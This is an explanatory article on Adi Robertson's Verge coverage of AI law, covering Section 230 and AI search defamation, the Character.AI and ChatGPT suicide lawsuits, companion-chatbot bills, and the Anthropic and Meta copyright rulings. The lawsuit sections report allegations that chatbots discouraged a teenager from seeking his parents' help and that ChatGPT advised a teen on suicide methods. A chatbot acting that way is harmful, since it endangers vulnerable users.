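# Adi Robertson's Verge coverage of AI law, lawsuits and regulation

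## Adi Robertson's work at The Verge and how to read it

Adi Robertson is a journalist and editor at The Verge, a US technology news site. She joined in 2011, the year the site launched, and writes about online speech, copyright and the regulation of internet companies. Since 2023 she has also covered the law on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Her coverage includes lawsuits over what chatbots tell people and over the books and articles used to train them, as well as bills against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people.

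Her beat used to be wider than policy. A speaker biography from her time as a senior reporter, Silicon Flatirons' *Adi Robertson*, lists law and content moderation alongside games and virtual reality, and credits her with designing several web games, including *You Have To Ban The President*. When she spoke at AWE, an augmented reality trade show, in 2024, the subjects listed in her billing included DIY biohacking, survival horror games and the history of computing. The Verge's staff list of December 2025 put her first under policy, as senior tech and policy editor, and her author page still listed her in that post in June 2026. That month, Penske Media acquired The Verge from Vox Media and put it under a new subsidiary, PMX, a deal that TheWrap's *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch* describes.

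### The law behind the coverage

Section 230 is the 1996 US law under which courts generally may not treat an online service as the publisher of information supplied by someone else. If a customer posts a lie about a plumber on a review site, the plumber can sue the customer but usually not the site. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation* describes the law as placing responsibility on the person who posts. Congress excluded copyright claims from the law, so online copyright disputes have developed separately. The law's limit to information supplied by someone else makes it hard to apply to AI, because a chatbot composes its own sentences.

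A First Amendment defence is the argument that a lawsuit or law fails because it would punish speech protected by the US Constitution. People often confuse it with Section 230, which can shield a site from liability for words someone else supplied, even if those words are unlawful. The First Amendment defence depends on whether the law may punish the words at all, whoever supplied them. Techdirt, a technology policy blog that strongly defends Section 230, argues that many complaints about the statute are really complaints about the Constitution. For example, a reader angry that a site leaves up an offensive post blames Section 230, when the First Amendment probably protects the post anyway. The difference matters when reading Robertson, whose doubts about banning deepfakes outright, for instance, are based on the First Amendment and would stand even if Congress repealed Section 230.

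Fair use is the US copyright rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on its market. In *How AI copyright lawsuits could make the whole industry go extinct*, The Verge's editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, called this "a very vibes-based situation" and wrote that one court's finding is no precedent for the next. He was right that the test makes outcomes hard to predict, but his claim about precedent is a little too strong. An appeals court's reading of the law binds the trial courts below it, though judges must weigh the factors again for each new set of facts.

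Headlines also tend to blur the differences between a statute, a court ruling and an agency's enforcement. A legislature passes a statute, which sets a general rule. A court ruling settles a particular dispute, and how far it binds other courts depends on the rank of the court that issued it. In enforcement, a regulator or prosecutor chooses whom to pursue under existing rules. The TikTok ban involved all three. Congress passed a law to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and President Biden signed it. Robertson posted live from the Supreme Court argument over TikTok's challenge, and in January 2025 the justices upheld the law. President Trump then declined to enforce it, a decision covered in The Verge's *Trump’s first 100 days*, so Americans could still open the app despite the statute and the ruling.

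### What each kind of piece shows about her views

Robertson's signed opinion essays are the best evidence of what she thinks, because in them she states a thesis and defends it. In a 2025 essay, for example, she called the Take It Down Act, a law on sexual images shared without consent, a weapon. Her reported analysis combines the arguments of the parties to a case with her own reading of where those arguments are weak, so a reader has to check whose view each claim expresses. A claim attributed to a lawyer, judge or senator is that person's view. Her own views are harder still to identify in co-written pieces, such as a 2023 news story on net neutrality with Jess Weatherbed and a 2026 collection of trial evidence with Hayden Field, where no sentence can safely be attributed to her alone.

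Short posts, a few lines each, also fill The Verge's home page and often link to someone else's work. In one, Robertson recommends a newsletter by Molly White, a writer on technology, about AI companies and open-access publishing. Robertson adds only one sentence of her own, which says that White "cogently outlines" the problems on both sides. The argument that follows, that AI models may bleed dry the free knowledge projects they depend on, is a quotation from White. Robertson's praise shows that she approves of White's case, but it would be a stretch to cite Robertson for every part of it.

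Other posts reveal more of Robertson's own opinion. When she linked to a critique of a short story that an AI system had written for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, she added in her own voice that the story, "like a lot of AI text, scans well without exactly adding up." Her headlines, however, can mislead. She put "You can't even give yourself cancer anymore, because of woke" above a link to Max Read's prediction of a political movement in favour of smoking. The headline is a joke in the voice of the people Read was describing, but a search engine will not label it as a joke.

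Live court coverage mostly relays what other people in the room say, so readers can mistake their views for Robertson's. She headed one Supreme Court post with a question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a decision made by an algorithm is not speech too. The question may not reflect even Barrett's opinion, since justices often ask questions to test a lawyer. During the TikTok argument, Robertson relayed an analogy from the company's attorney about China kidnapping Jeff Bezos's children to force propaganda into *The Washington Post*, and added only a dry aside that the attorney was against it. She does sometimes give her own opinion. At the US government's antitrust trial of Google in 2023, she complained that nobody could tell whether the Justice Department might post trial exhibits online, reminded readers that the exhibits were public records, and finished with "Frustrating!"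 She was expressing a view on open courts, not on whether Google broke the law.

Posts on social networks are weaker evidence than any of this. A writer can post in seconds, often in reply to something a later reader cannot see, so a post is best used to confirm a view she has set out at length elsewhere. Podcasts fall in between, because the speaker has time to explain herself but the host chooses the questions.

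### Stuart Russell at the Musk v. Altman trial

Live posts from spring 2026 on Elon Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show how easily a remark's meaning can change when it is repeated outside the courtroom. Musk had invested $38 million in OpenAI's first years and accused Altman and his top deputy of turning the company toward profit without Musk's knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On May 4, Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and veteran AI safety researcher, to testify.

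Robertson followed the testimony almost minute by minute. Russell began with the benefits of AI, such as predicting the structure of proteins, then moved on to the harms of algorithmic discrimination, chatbots that reinforce delusions, and large-scale job losses. OpenAI's side objected that this was speculative. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, asked Musk's lawyer to move on, but he asked about jobs again, and she sustained another objection. When Russell mentioned Mythos, a model from the rival company Anthropic, the opposing lawyer had it struck from the record as outside the scope. By then, 20 of the 30 minutes allotted for Russell's direct testimony had passed. Robertson wrote that none of it "particularly relates to OpenAI so far" and that it was "basically a generic overview of AI risks".

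That last phrase is a judgement about relevance to the trial, though out of context it could look like a dismissal of AI's dangers. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a promise to keep it a nonprofit, and a witness could be right about every danger on Russell's list without showing that anyone broke a promise. Robertson neither disputed nor endorsed any item on the list. She said that Musk kept treating AI risk as central to the trial despite the judge's limits. SecurityWeek also reported those limits, writing that Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the technology's dangers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that she had made this clear early on.

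eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* found the same gap. It took the testimony more seriously as an account of AI risk but still concluded that it did not, on its own, show a breach of any founding commitment. The testimony may have been meant to be "generic". Russell's job was to give background and establish that AI is dangerous enough to worry about, according to PoweredbyAI's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, a copy of a TechCrunch report.

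There was still some reason to call him. Musk's lawyers relied on old emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed the need for a public-spirited counterweight to Google DeepMind. If fear of the technology was part of the reason for founding a nonprofit, evidence that the fear was reasonable helps explain why the promise mattered, though it doesn't prove that the promise was binding or that anyone broke it. Robertson also posted when a third of his time remained, which is why she wrote "so far". Press accounts of the testimony include a warning about a winner-take-all race to build advanced AI, which is more relevant to how a company like OpenAI behaves than anything in her post.

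The verdict did not settle whether she was right. After two hours of deliberation, the nine advisory jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding on May 18 and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on the filing deadline, it remains unclear how much Russell's evidence would have helped.

Robertson came closer to giving a view on AI risk in February 2024, when she told Patel that the people building AI were trying to hype it in a way that sounds "terrifying and world ending". This remark is mostly about how companies talk, and she added later in the conversation that everyone was still waiting to see how disruptive the technology would be. Neither comment is a good basis for estimating how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

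### Who was actually speaking

That conversation took place on *Decoder*, the podcast that Patel hosts, and it is a good source for her general outlook. Patel asked her how AI fakes might affect that year's US election and what the law could do about them. She thought much of the problem was old. People had used doctored nude photographs for harassment long before AI, though she expected AI to "scale up" the abuse and make it harder to ignore. She was comfortable with specific rules for specific harms, such as an existing law against robocalls that could already deal with a cloned Joe Biden telling voters to stay home. She was warier of broad new rights over a person's likeness, which can also cover parody, satire and news reporting. She was "cagey" about expanding defamation law because powerful people tend to use it against those who cannot afford a defence. She said that when a new technology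 arrives, some people decide that it is categorically different and that the First Amendment should not apply, and that she always hopes "we don't go there".

Automatic transcripts of the episode don't label the speakers, so it is easy to confuse the host's lines with the guest's. Patel is the one who says in this episode that copyright is the only real law on the internet, a favourite claim of his.

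*Decoder* re-released the episode in August 2024. Robertson returned in 2025 to discuss the Take It Down Act in The Verge's *Why Trump can’t be trusted with Congress’ new anti-deepfake bill*, and again on May 1 of that year for The Verge's *What Trump has broken in 100 days* (2025), which covered six stories from the start of Trump's second term. She had run the site's series on those hundred days and commissioned an article about Brendan Carr, the chair of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. Patel's introduction calls Carr "an unserious, censorious hack" and mentions in the next sentence that Robertson commissioned the article. The insult is Patel's, and the commission shows only that Robertson thought Carr's conduct deserved a story. She also appeared on The Verge's other main podcast, *The Vergecast*, in June 2025 to discuss two copyright rulings.

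Sarah Jeong, a Verge features editor and former lawyer, was the guest on the 2024 *Decoder* episode about AI copyright lawsuits, which discussed a possible "extinction-level event" for the industry. People might assume the guest was Robertson, because The Verge's show notes place the episode a week before her own on deepfakes, in the same series on generative AI. The copyright episode is therefore no basis for saying that Robertson forecast the industry's extinction.

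The same care applies to The Verge's January 2026 article on the law and Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Hayden Field, the site's senior AI reporter, wrote it. Field works on the same policy desk as Robertson and shared a byline with her on the Musk trial, so their work often appears together. Elizabeth Lopatto, a senior reporter at The Verge, also covered the trial and was the guest on the May 2026 episode of the site's *Decoder with Nilay Patel* about the case.

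## Who is liable for what an AI system says

In February 2023, Google and Microsoft were racing to add chatbots to their search engines. Bard and the new Bing answered queries with a written summary and footnotes instead of a list of links. In their first demonstrations, Bard got an astronomy fact wrong and Bing made up financial results for a real company. Robertson's article *The Supreme Court could be about to decide the legal fate of AI search* considered whether Section 230 would protect the companies if an error like that defamed someone.

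Robertson was writing a week before the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a suit to hold YouTube responsible for recommending terrorist accounts to its users. The case was the justices' first chance in 27 years to interpret Section 230, and anything they said about recommendation algorithms might also apply to chatbots.

### Robertson's argument about AI search

Section 230's protection depends on who supplied the words, and the statute treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" as a supplier. An ordinary search engine that links to a page containing a lie can argue that the page's author supplied the lie. Robertson expected many future cases to depend on whether an AI search engine was repeating someone else's unlawful speech or producing its own.

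A service can make limited edits to other people's content without losing its protection under Section 230. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor who wrote a history of the law, gave Robertson the example of a news site that corrects the grammar of a defamatory comment. The site stays protected because the accusation is still the commenter's. Robertson reasoned that an AI tool that only tweaks some words might be protected too. But when a model invents a fact, there is no outside author. She thought the company would then be on "shaky legal ground under any version of Section 230", and that nobody would know how shaky until a court ruled.

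Liability for accurate summaries was less clear. If a blog falsely accuses a dentist of fraud and a search engine condenses the post into one sentence, that sentence adds no new allegation, but the blogger did not write it. Robertson thought *Gonzalez* could make such summaries risky. If services lost their immunity when they promoted or organized other people's posts, judges might decide that they also lost it when they summarized them. She also expected judges to be less generous to chatbots than to older search engines, partly because of a backlash against technology companies and partly because chatbots present search results as the direct speech of a digital persona.

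Even a company without Section 230 protection would not automatically lose, because the plaintiff would still have to prove defamation, including that the statement was false and did harm.

In an aside, Robertson said she was ambivalent about the term "artificial intelligence" because language models were "basically very sophisticated autopredict tools". This view was common in early 2023 and described how the models produced text, one likely word after another, but it soon became a poor guide to what they could do. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Her legal argument doesn't depend on the remark, since a company can be responsible for a sentence however its software produced it.

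### The coaxed accusation

Robertson also raised a hypothetical that tests her own reasoning, in which a user enters dozens of queries to push Bard into falsely saying that a celebrity committed murder. She asked whether the law should treat this the same as Bard making the accusation when someone just searches for the celebrity's name, and wrote that no judge had ruled on the question.

Section 230 might protect Google from liability for part of the answer the user coaxed from Bard. If the user typed the accusation and Bard repeated it, Bard did little more than Kosseff's news site did. But if the user only hinted, and Bard supplied a victim and a date, Google's system developed those details at least "in part". A court would have to read the whole conversation to decide which happened.

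Defamation law separates the two situations more clearly. The plaintiff must show that the statement reached someone else and that a reasonable reader would take it as fact. The user who spent an afternoon extracting the murder story knows it is false, and nobody else has seen it. If he then posts it as true, he is the obvious person to sue. An answer to a plain name search may reach thousands of people who have no reason to doubt it. Even then, a celebrity would have to prove "actual malice", meaning the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

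A real case with some of these features followed within months. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that Walters was accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit that did not involve him. Riehl had asked for a summary of the lawsuit and was not trying to elicit an accusation. He checked the answer and found it was false. Techdirt's *OpenAI Sued For Defamation Over ChatGPT ‘Hallucination’* (2023) argued that this caused no harm and warned that if OpenAI were liable, people could ask ChatGPT to fabricate stories and then sue over them.

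Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* pointed out that nobody at OpenAI had known about the false statement, unless Walters had told the company. A company is in a weaker position if it keeps repeating a falsehood after a complaint. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, thought the complaint could fail even without Section 230, and it did. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI because a reader in Riehl's position, who had been warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. Walters had also failed to show fault or damages.

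### Whose words are they?

On May 18, 2023, the Supreme Court held in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that the plaintiffs had no claim under anti-terrorism law. It then declined to address Section 230 in *Gonzalez*, as The Illusion of More's *AI, Search, & Section 230* explains. Robertson's warning about accurate summaries applied only if the Court narrowed the statute, so that part of her article remained hypothetical. The older question of who had created the words was still open.

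Justice Neil Gorsuch had brought up AI during the argument, and GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reads his remark as suggesting that the statute would not protect chatbots. Remarks at oral argument are not binding, but Senator Ron Wyden and former representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, also said in 2023 that it does not cover generative AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that usually defends the statute, agrees with them, as does Matt Perault, then at the University of North Carolina, who debated the point with Miers on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal and national security site.

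Miers argues for immunity on the grounds that ChatGPT writes nothing until a user prompts it and builds its answers from text that other people wrote. In her view, the model is a tool for processing third-party information, much like the software that completes a search query or picks a snippet from a web page. She also worries that without immunity, the cost of lawsuits would fall hardest on small developers.

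The disagreement is largely about how much a service can add before it becomes a co-author. In a case about Roommates.com, a federal appeals court found that the site had lost immunity by requiring users to disclose protected characteristics in a drop-down menu. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* uses that case to argue that generative AI falls outside the statute, since even courts that read Section 230 broadly were dealing with speech by third parties. Miers's argument is strongest for close summaries and for answers that a user has coaxed out of a model, and much weaker for a case like Walters's, where neither Riehl's question nor the lawsuit he asked about contained the accusation. Wyden and Cox can speak reliably about what they meant in 1996, but judges will start with the text of the statute.

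Robertson's sliding scale has held up better than always granting or always denying immunity. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) argues that immunity depends on a system's technical details and that AI should not be categorically immune. One expert told Fortune (2025) that immunity often still applies when AI pulls quotes or snippets as a search engine does. But such a rule rewards a company for copying text word for word, which may increase its exposure to copyright claims.

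Congress has not settled the matter. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity, but it did not pass. In January 2025, Robertson linked to legal scholar Eric Goldman's prediction that Section 230 itself would probably not survive until 2026, but the law was still in force when that year began.

### The Munich ruling and US courts in 2026

A German court has since ruled on a question close to Robertson's original one. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I held Google liable after its AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, falsely tied two local publishing companies to subscription traps and fraud. According to DW, Google's system had linked the publishers with information about other, genuinely shady companies and invented connections. The court issued a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

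PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the written reasoning. The judges found that the overviews used their own wording and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. They added that treating the overviews like search results would leave the victims with no legal remedy. The finding about missing sources is consistent with Robertson's view of invented facts. The finding about wording could apply more widely, because a faithful summary is also in Google's words. A court that relied on it alone might hold Google liable for the sentence about the dentist.

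The Munich judges also rejected Google's argument that users can check an answer for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, a defence that had helped OpenAI in Georgia. The facts partly explain the different outcomes, since Riehl had seen warnings and did check, while the Munich court found that nothing in the overview signalled that it might be unreliable. But the two courts also disagreed about who should bear the risk when a reader is careless. Schneier on Security (2026) places the Munich ruling in an old dispute over whether an internet company is more like a phone company, which carries whatever callers say, or a newspaper, which chooses its words.

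Robertson covered the decision in a short post, for which she wrote only a headline and one line calling it an "early decision" that distinguished AI summaries from conventional search. The explanation beneath came from The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). "Early" was a sensible word because Google said it would appeal, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the court's theory of liability unusual, but that theory is based on German law and does not interpret Section 230.

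US courts have produced less law on AI defamation than the number of suits might suggest. Companies have settled most of the cases or won dismissal, often before a judge issued a substantive ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, but Google chose to fight when he sued it in October 2025, as Robertson's colleague Feiner reported in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Google's defences include the claim that no identifiable audience relied on what the chatbot said, according to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*. A defamation claim over the coaxed murder story would have the same weakness.

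Plaintiffs have done better with claims about how a company designed its product. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in April 2026 that courts had been willing to judge such claims under traditional legal principles without discussing Section 230. The firm expected AI developers to face more legal risk from defective design claims than from claims that would traditionally trigger the statute. Much of the early litigation over design concerned Character.AI.

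### The Character.AI suits

Character.AI lets people talk with fictional characters that users create on top of the company's language model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Roth (2024) reported the filing for The Verge in *Character.AI and Google sued after chatbot-obsessed teen’s death*. Garcia, a lawyer, described herself in her written Senate testimony, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), as the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide.

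Two months later, Robertson (2024) covered a second suit in *Character.AI sued again over ‘harmful’ messages sent to teens*. A Texas family said that their son, identified as J.F., began using the service at 15, became angry and anxious, and started to harm himself. His lawyers produced screenshots in which bots discouraged him from asking his parents for help. Robertson wrote that the company was an easy target because it was popular with teenagers, had ties to Google, and was built around role-play that could become sexualized. She called the claim of defective design a popular legal gambit that was "far from ironclad", and said that the theory that chatbot makers are liable for whatever their bots produce was mostly untested.

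Garcia's case provided a partial test on May 21, 2025, when Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of it. Robertson's *Are Character AI’s chatbots protected speech?* focused on the First Amendment, because the companies had compared using the service to talking with a video game character or joining a social network, both of which courts protect as speech. Robertson wrote that if the comparison succeeded, a liability suit would probably be much harder to win.

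Conway found that the companies had relied on analogy without explaining why the resemblance mattered. Video games receive protection because they communicate ideas, so the companies had to show that a chatbot's output does the same. They also invoked users' right to receive speech. According to Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025), Conway tied that right to a speaker who intends to say something. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

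Conway declined to decide in the companies' favour, but left them free to argue the point again later. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition overstated the ruling in its headline, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, although the article quotes Robertson and acknowledges that Conway had not necessarily ruled on the speech question. The Verge's headline, which said the court "isn't sure", was more accurate.

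Robertson expected the outcome to depend largely on whether Character.AI was legally a "product". Product liability law usually covers physical goods, and courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. Conway's ruling cited a case in which the makers of *Mortal Kombat* escaped liability for allegedly addicting players and inspiring them to kill. Robertson noted that people write a game's dialogue much more directly than a chatbot's replies, which depend heavily on what the user types. That makes the replies look less like the company's deliberate expression, which helps Garcia. The same fact could help the company in a different case, since a defendant relying on Section 230 would want to emphasize the user's contribution.

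Conway avoided some of the difficulty by looking at the app's features. Garcia had complained that the service failed to confirm users' ages and gave them no meaningful way to exclude indecent content. A court can judge both complaints without treating any particular sentence as defective. Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that the company misled users into thinking its characters were real people, some of them licensed therapists, and another based on a rule against adults communicating sexually with minors online. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Garcia had not yet proved any of them.

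Robertson quoted a critic, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Branum called the First Amendment analysis "pretty thin" and argued that chatbot output can express the choices of the people who design the model. She also sympathized with the judge, saying the issues were new and "genuinely tough". Her organization later took a side in the case, filing a joint brief with EFF, another digital rights group, on the kinds of protected speech that chatbots can involve.

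The free speech group FIRE objected more strongly and asked for an immediate appeal. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), it warned that if AI output has no First Amendment protection, the government will have "almost limitless power" over what these systems may tell people. The fear is reasonable, since a government could use such power against chatbots that criticize it. But protecting the output as speech would not have ended Garcia's whole case. Speakers can still be liable for fraud and defamation, and the court would have had to address her complaints about age checks and product design separately. Branum's criticism seems fair, and so does Conway's decision to wait for more evidence about how the system works.

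No appeals court ruled on the question before the case ended. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so her case will not produce a verdict on the design claims. Fortune reported that Character.AI never raised Section 230 as a defence, so the case did not test that law either. A company that calls a chatbot's words its own protected speech would struggle to argue that someone else supplied them, although Character.AI partly avoided this problem by invoking its users' rights.

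### Later suits and bills on companion chatbots

Robertson's phrase "far from ironclad" is still accurate, but the design theory has helped families more than the phrase suggests. Surviving a motion to dismiss gives plaintiffs access to a company's internal documents and puts pressure on the company to settle. By mid-October 2025, families of teenagers had filed six suits against Character.AI and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

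One lawsuit came from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help draft a note. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer, quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, it says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, in which case a court would have to decide whether repeated warnings are enough when the conversation continues. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, the case's implications are harder to confine to the role-playing services that Robertson had singled out as obvious targets.

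Character.AI changed its product while the suits were pending, though no court had ordered it to. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, citing questions from regulators as part of the reason.

Legislators have considered similar restrictions. In her report on Conway's ruling, Robertson mentioned California's LEAD Act, which would have barred children from using companion chatbots, and predicted that companies would challenge such rules partly on First Amendment grounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In Congress, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age verification. According to The Record, critics say the bill is worded so broadly that it could keep children from using chatbots for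 homework help.

ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that many young people use companions as tutors or to practise social skills and don't confuse them with friends. A rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, relies on parental consent and family accounts without requiring age checks. Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* notes that a child who lies about their age would largely escape its protections. Hawley's GUARD Act also seems written with a constitutional challenge in mind. Its original text, published by the U.S. Congress, calls protecting children from these chatbots "a compelling governmental interest", which the government must show to defend a law that restricts speech because of its content.

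## Copyright: training, outputs and access to the web

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so AI companies sued by authors usually rely on fair use instead. In June 2025, two federal judges in Northern California ruled on that defence within days of each other. William Alsup heard a case against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Vince Chhabria heard one against Meta, which makes the Llama models. Both judges ruled for the companies on training, meaning the copying of works to build a model.

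The Verge published Robertson's analysis as *Did AI companies win a fight with authors? Technically*. Digitpatrox carries it without her byline as *Meta and Anthropic cases make AI copyright even more complicated*, but The Week's *Intellectual property* quotes a passage from it and credits her.

### How Alsup and Chhabria ruled

Both companies had downloaded huge collections of pirated books, though Anthropic later bought printed copies instead, tore off the covers and scanned the pages. Both judges found the training highly transformative, meaning it put the books to a new purpose. According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, they also agreed that authors could not defeat fair use by pointing to the fees they might have charged for training. That argument is circular because a company owes no fee for fair use.

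Alsup nonetheless held that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" was not fair use, and he ordered a trial on damages. Robertson called this a "poison pill" for AI companies. She also wrote that, for Alsup, training on pirated material was "a different story" from training on books a company had bought. This blurs his ruling slightly, because he objected to how Anthropic acquired and stored the books. A company that pirated a library would have the same problem even if it never trained a model on it.

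Chhabria instead considered the downloads together with the training they were for, so the use of pirate sites did not by itself defeat Meta's defence. But he was much less comfortable with training in general. He ruled for Meta because the authors had offered little evidence of harm to their sales, and wrote that his decision showed only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". Robertson took this as an invitation to better-prepared plaintiffs, joking that a written opinion cannot convey "a wink and a nod". Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge* read it the same way.

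Robertson wrote that Chhabria had "dismissed" the authors' complaint, which slightly overstates the ruling. Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on fair use, deciding that issue without a trial, but other issues survived. In *AI Copyright*, Contreras (2026) wrote that a trial on those issues was scheduled and attributed the fair use result to "poor lawyering".

Robertson discussed the authors' weak arguments on *The Vergecast* that week. Pierce (2025) wrote in the episode notes, *What Meta and Anthropic really won in court*, that both judges appeared "desperate for someone to come in and do better". That description fits Chhabria better than Alsup. Alsup said that authors could sue if Claude's output infringed their books, but Robertson's article describes him as potentially unsympathetic to the argument that Chhabria wanted to hear.

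### Market dilution

That argument was market dilution, the theory that AI training harms authors because it leads to large numbers of machine-made works that compete with theirs. Suppose a company trains a model on a romance novelist's books, and people use it to publish thousands of romances that copy none of her sentences or characters. She has no copyright claim against those books, but under Chhabria's theory a court should count her lost sales when it decides whether the company's copying of her novels was fair use. He thought this harm would often outweigh the transformative purpose of the copying, so companies would generally have to pay for permission.

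Alsup had rejected a version of this argument a couple of days earlier. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works, and wrote that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria thought Alsup had "brushed aside" the harm to the market, according to Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026).

Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren leaves out scale. No class of pupils can produce a thousand novels in a week, and judges weighing fair use are supposed to consider what would happen if the copying became widespread. Still, the new romances would be lawful if people had written them unaided, and Alsup identified a real difficulty with treating lawful competition as harm, since such a theory has no obvious limit. The novelist would also need evidence that she lost readers because of machine-made books, rather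 than changing tastes or a weak sequel.

Robertson summarized Chhabria's view of AI systems as basically that they're "spam machines", but she doubted his solution. She thought licence fees were very unlikely to shut the services down, which would leave "a spam-filled landscape with no room for future artists". This is the best point in her article, because the fees would go to writers whose books a company had copied, while much of the harm would fall on people who have yet to publish anything. Chhabria himself expected AI companies to find a way to pay and carry on, so even on his account the spam would continue. Robertson ended by asking, without answering, whether copyright was the right tool for protecting the future at all.

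### The Anthropic settlement

Robertson warned that the piracy claims could put many companies at risk of "almost inestimable financial damages". Anthropic soon agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle such claims. Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

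The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, far fewer than the 7 million pirated copies, partly because the list left out duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration. US law allows a court to award a fixed sum for each work without proof of financial loss. The sum ordinarily ranges from $750 to $30,000 but can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement, a figure that also appears in *Anthropic wins key US ruling on AI training in authors' copyright lawsuit*.

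| | Per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | about $360 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | about $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | about $72 billion |

Anthropic therefore paid about four times the ordinary minimum award and 2% of the maximum. Authors will receive less than the table suggests, because their publishers get a share and the lawyers' fees total about $101 million, or roughly $210 a book. In WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, Charles Graeber, one of the three lead plaintiffs, said the case had left him "much poorer" because of the work he had turned down. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of November 23,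 2026.

The deal also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training. The appeal that did reach the Ninth Circuit concerns which law firms get paid, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Anthropic lost a great deal of money but kept the ruling it most wanted, so the authors also won only "technically," to use Robertson's word.

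Robertson had predicted that the biggest companies could survive piracy penalties but that smaller ones, particularly open source developers, might not. Cohen, who writes the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, similarly compares the settlement to the ante in a card game, set too high for small startups to play. His argument is persuasive for developers who have already used pirated books. A new company could avoid the penalty by buying its books, a cost Robertson considered "not necessarily ruinous", but a university lab might struggle to afford even that.

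### Is training fair use?

EFF argues that training AI on copyrighted works is legal because it is a kind of learning from existing works. It says rightsholders who dislike what a model produces should not challenge the training itself, since a rule against learning from other people's work would threaten free expression well beyond AI. In a brief supporting OpenAI, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, says companies copy the works to analyse them and do not offer the copies to anyone to read.

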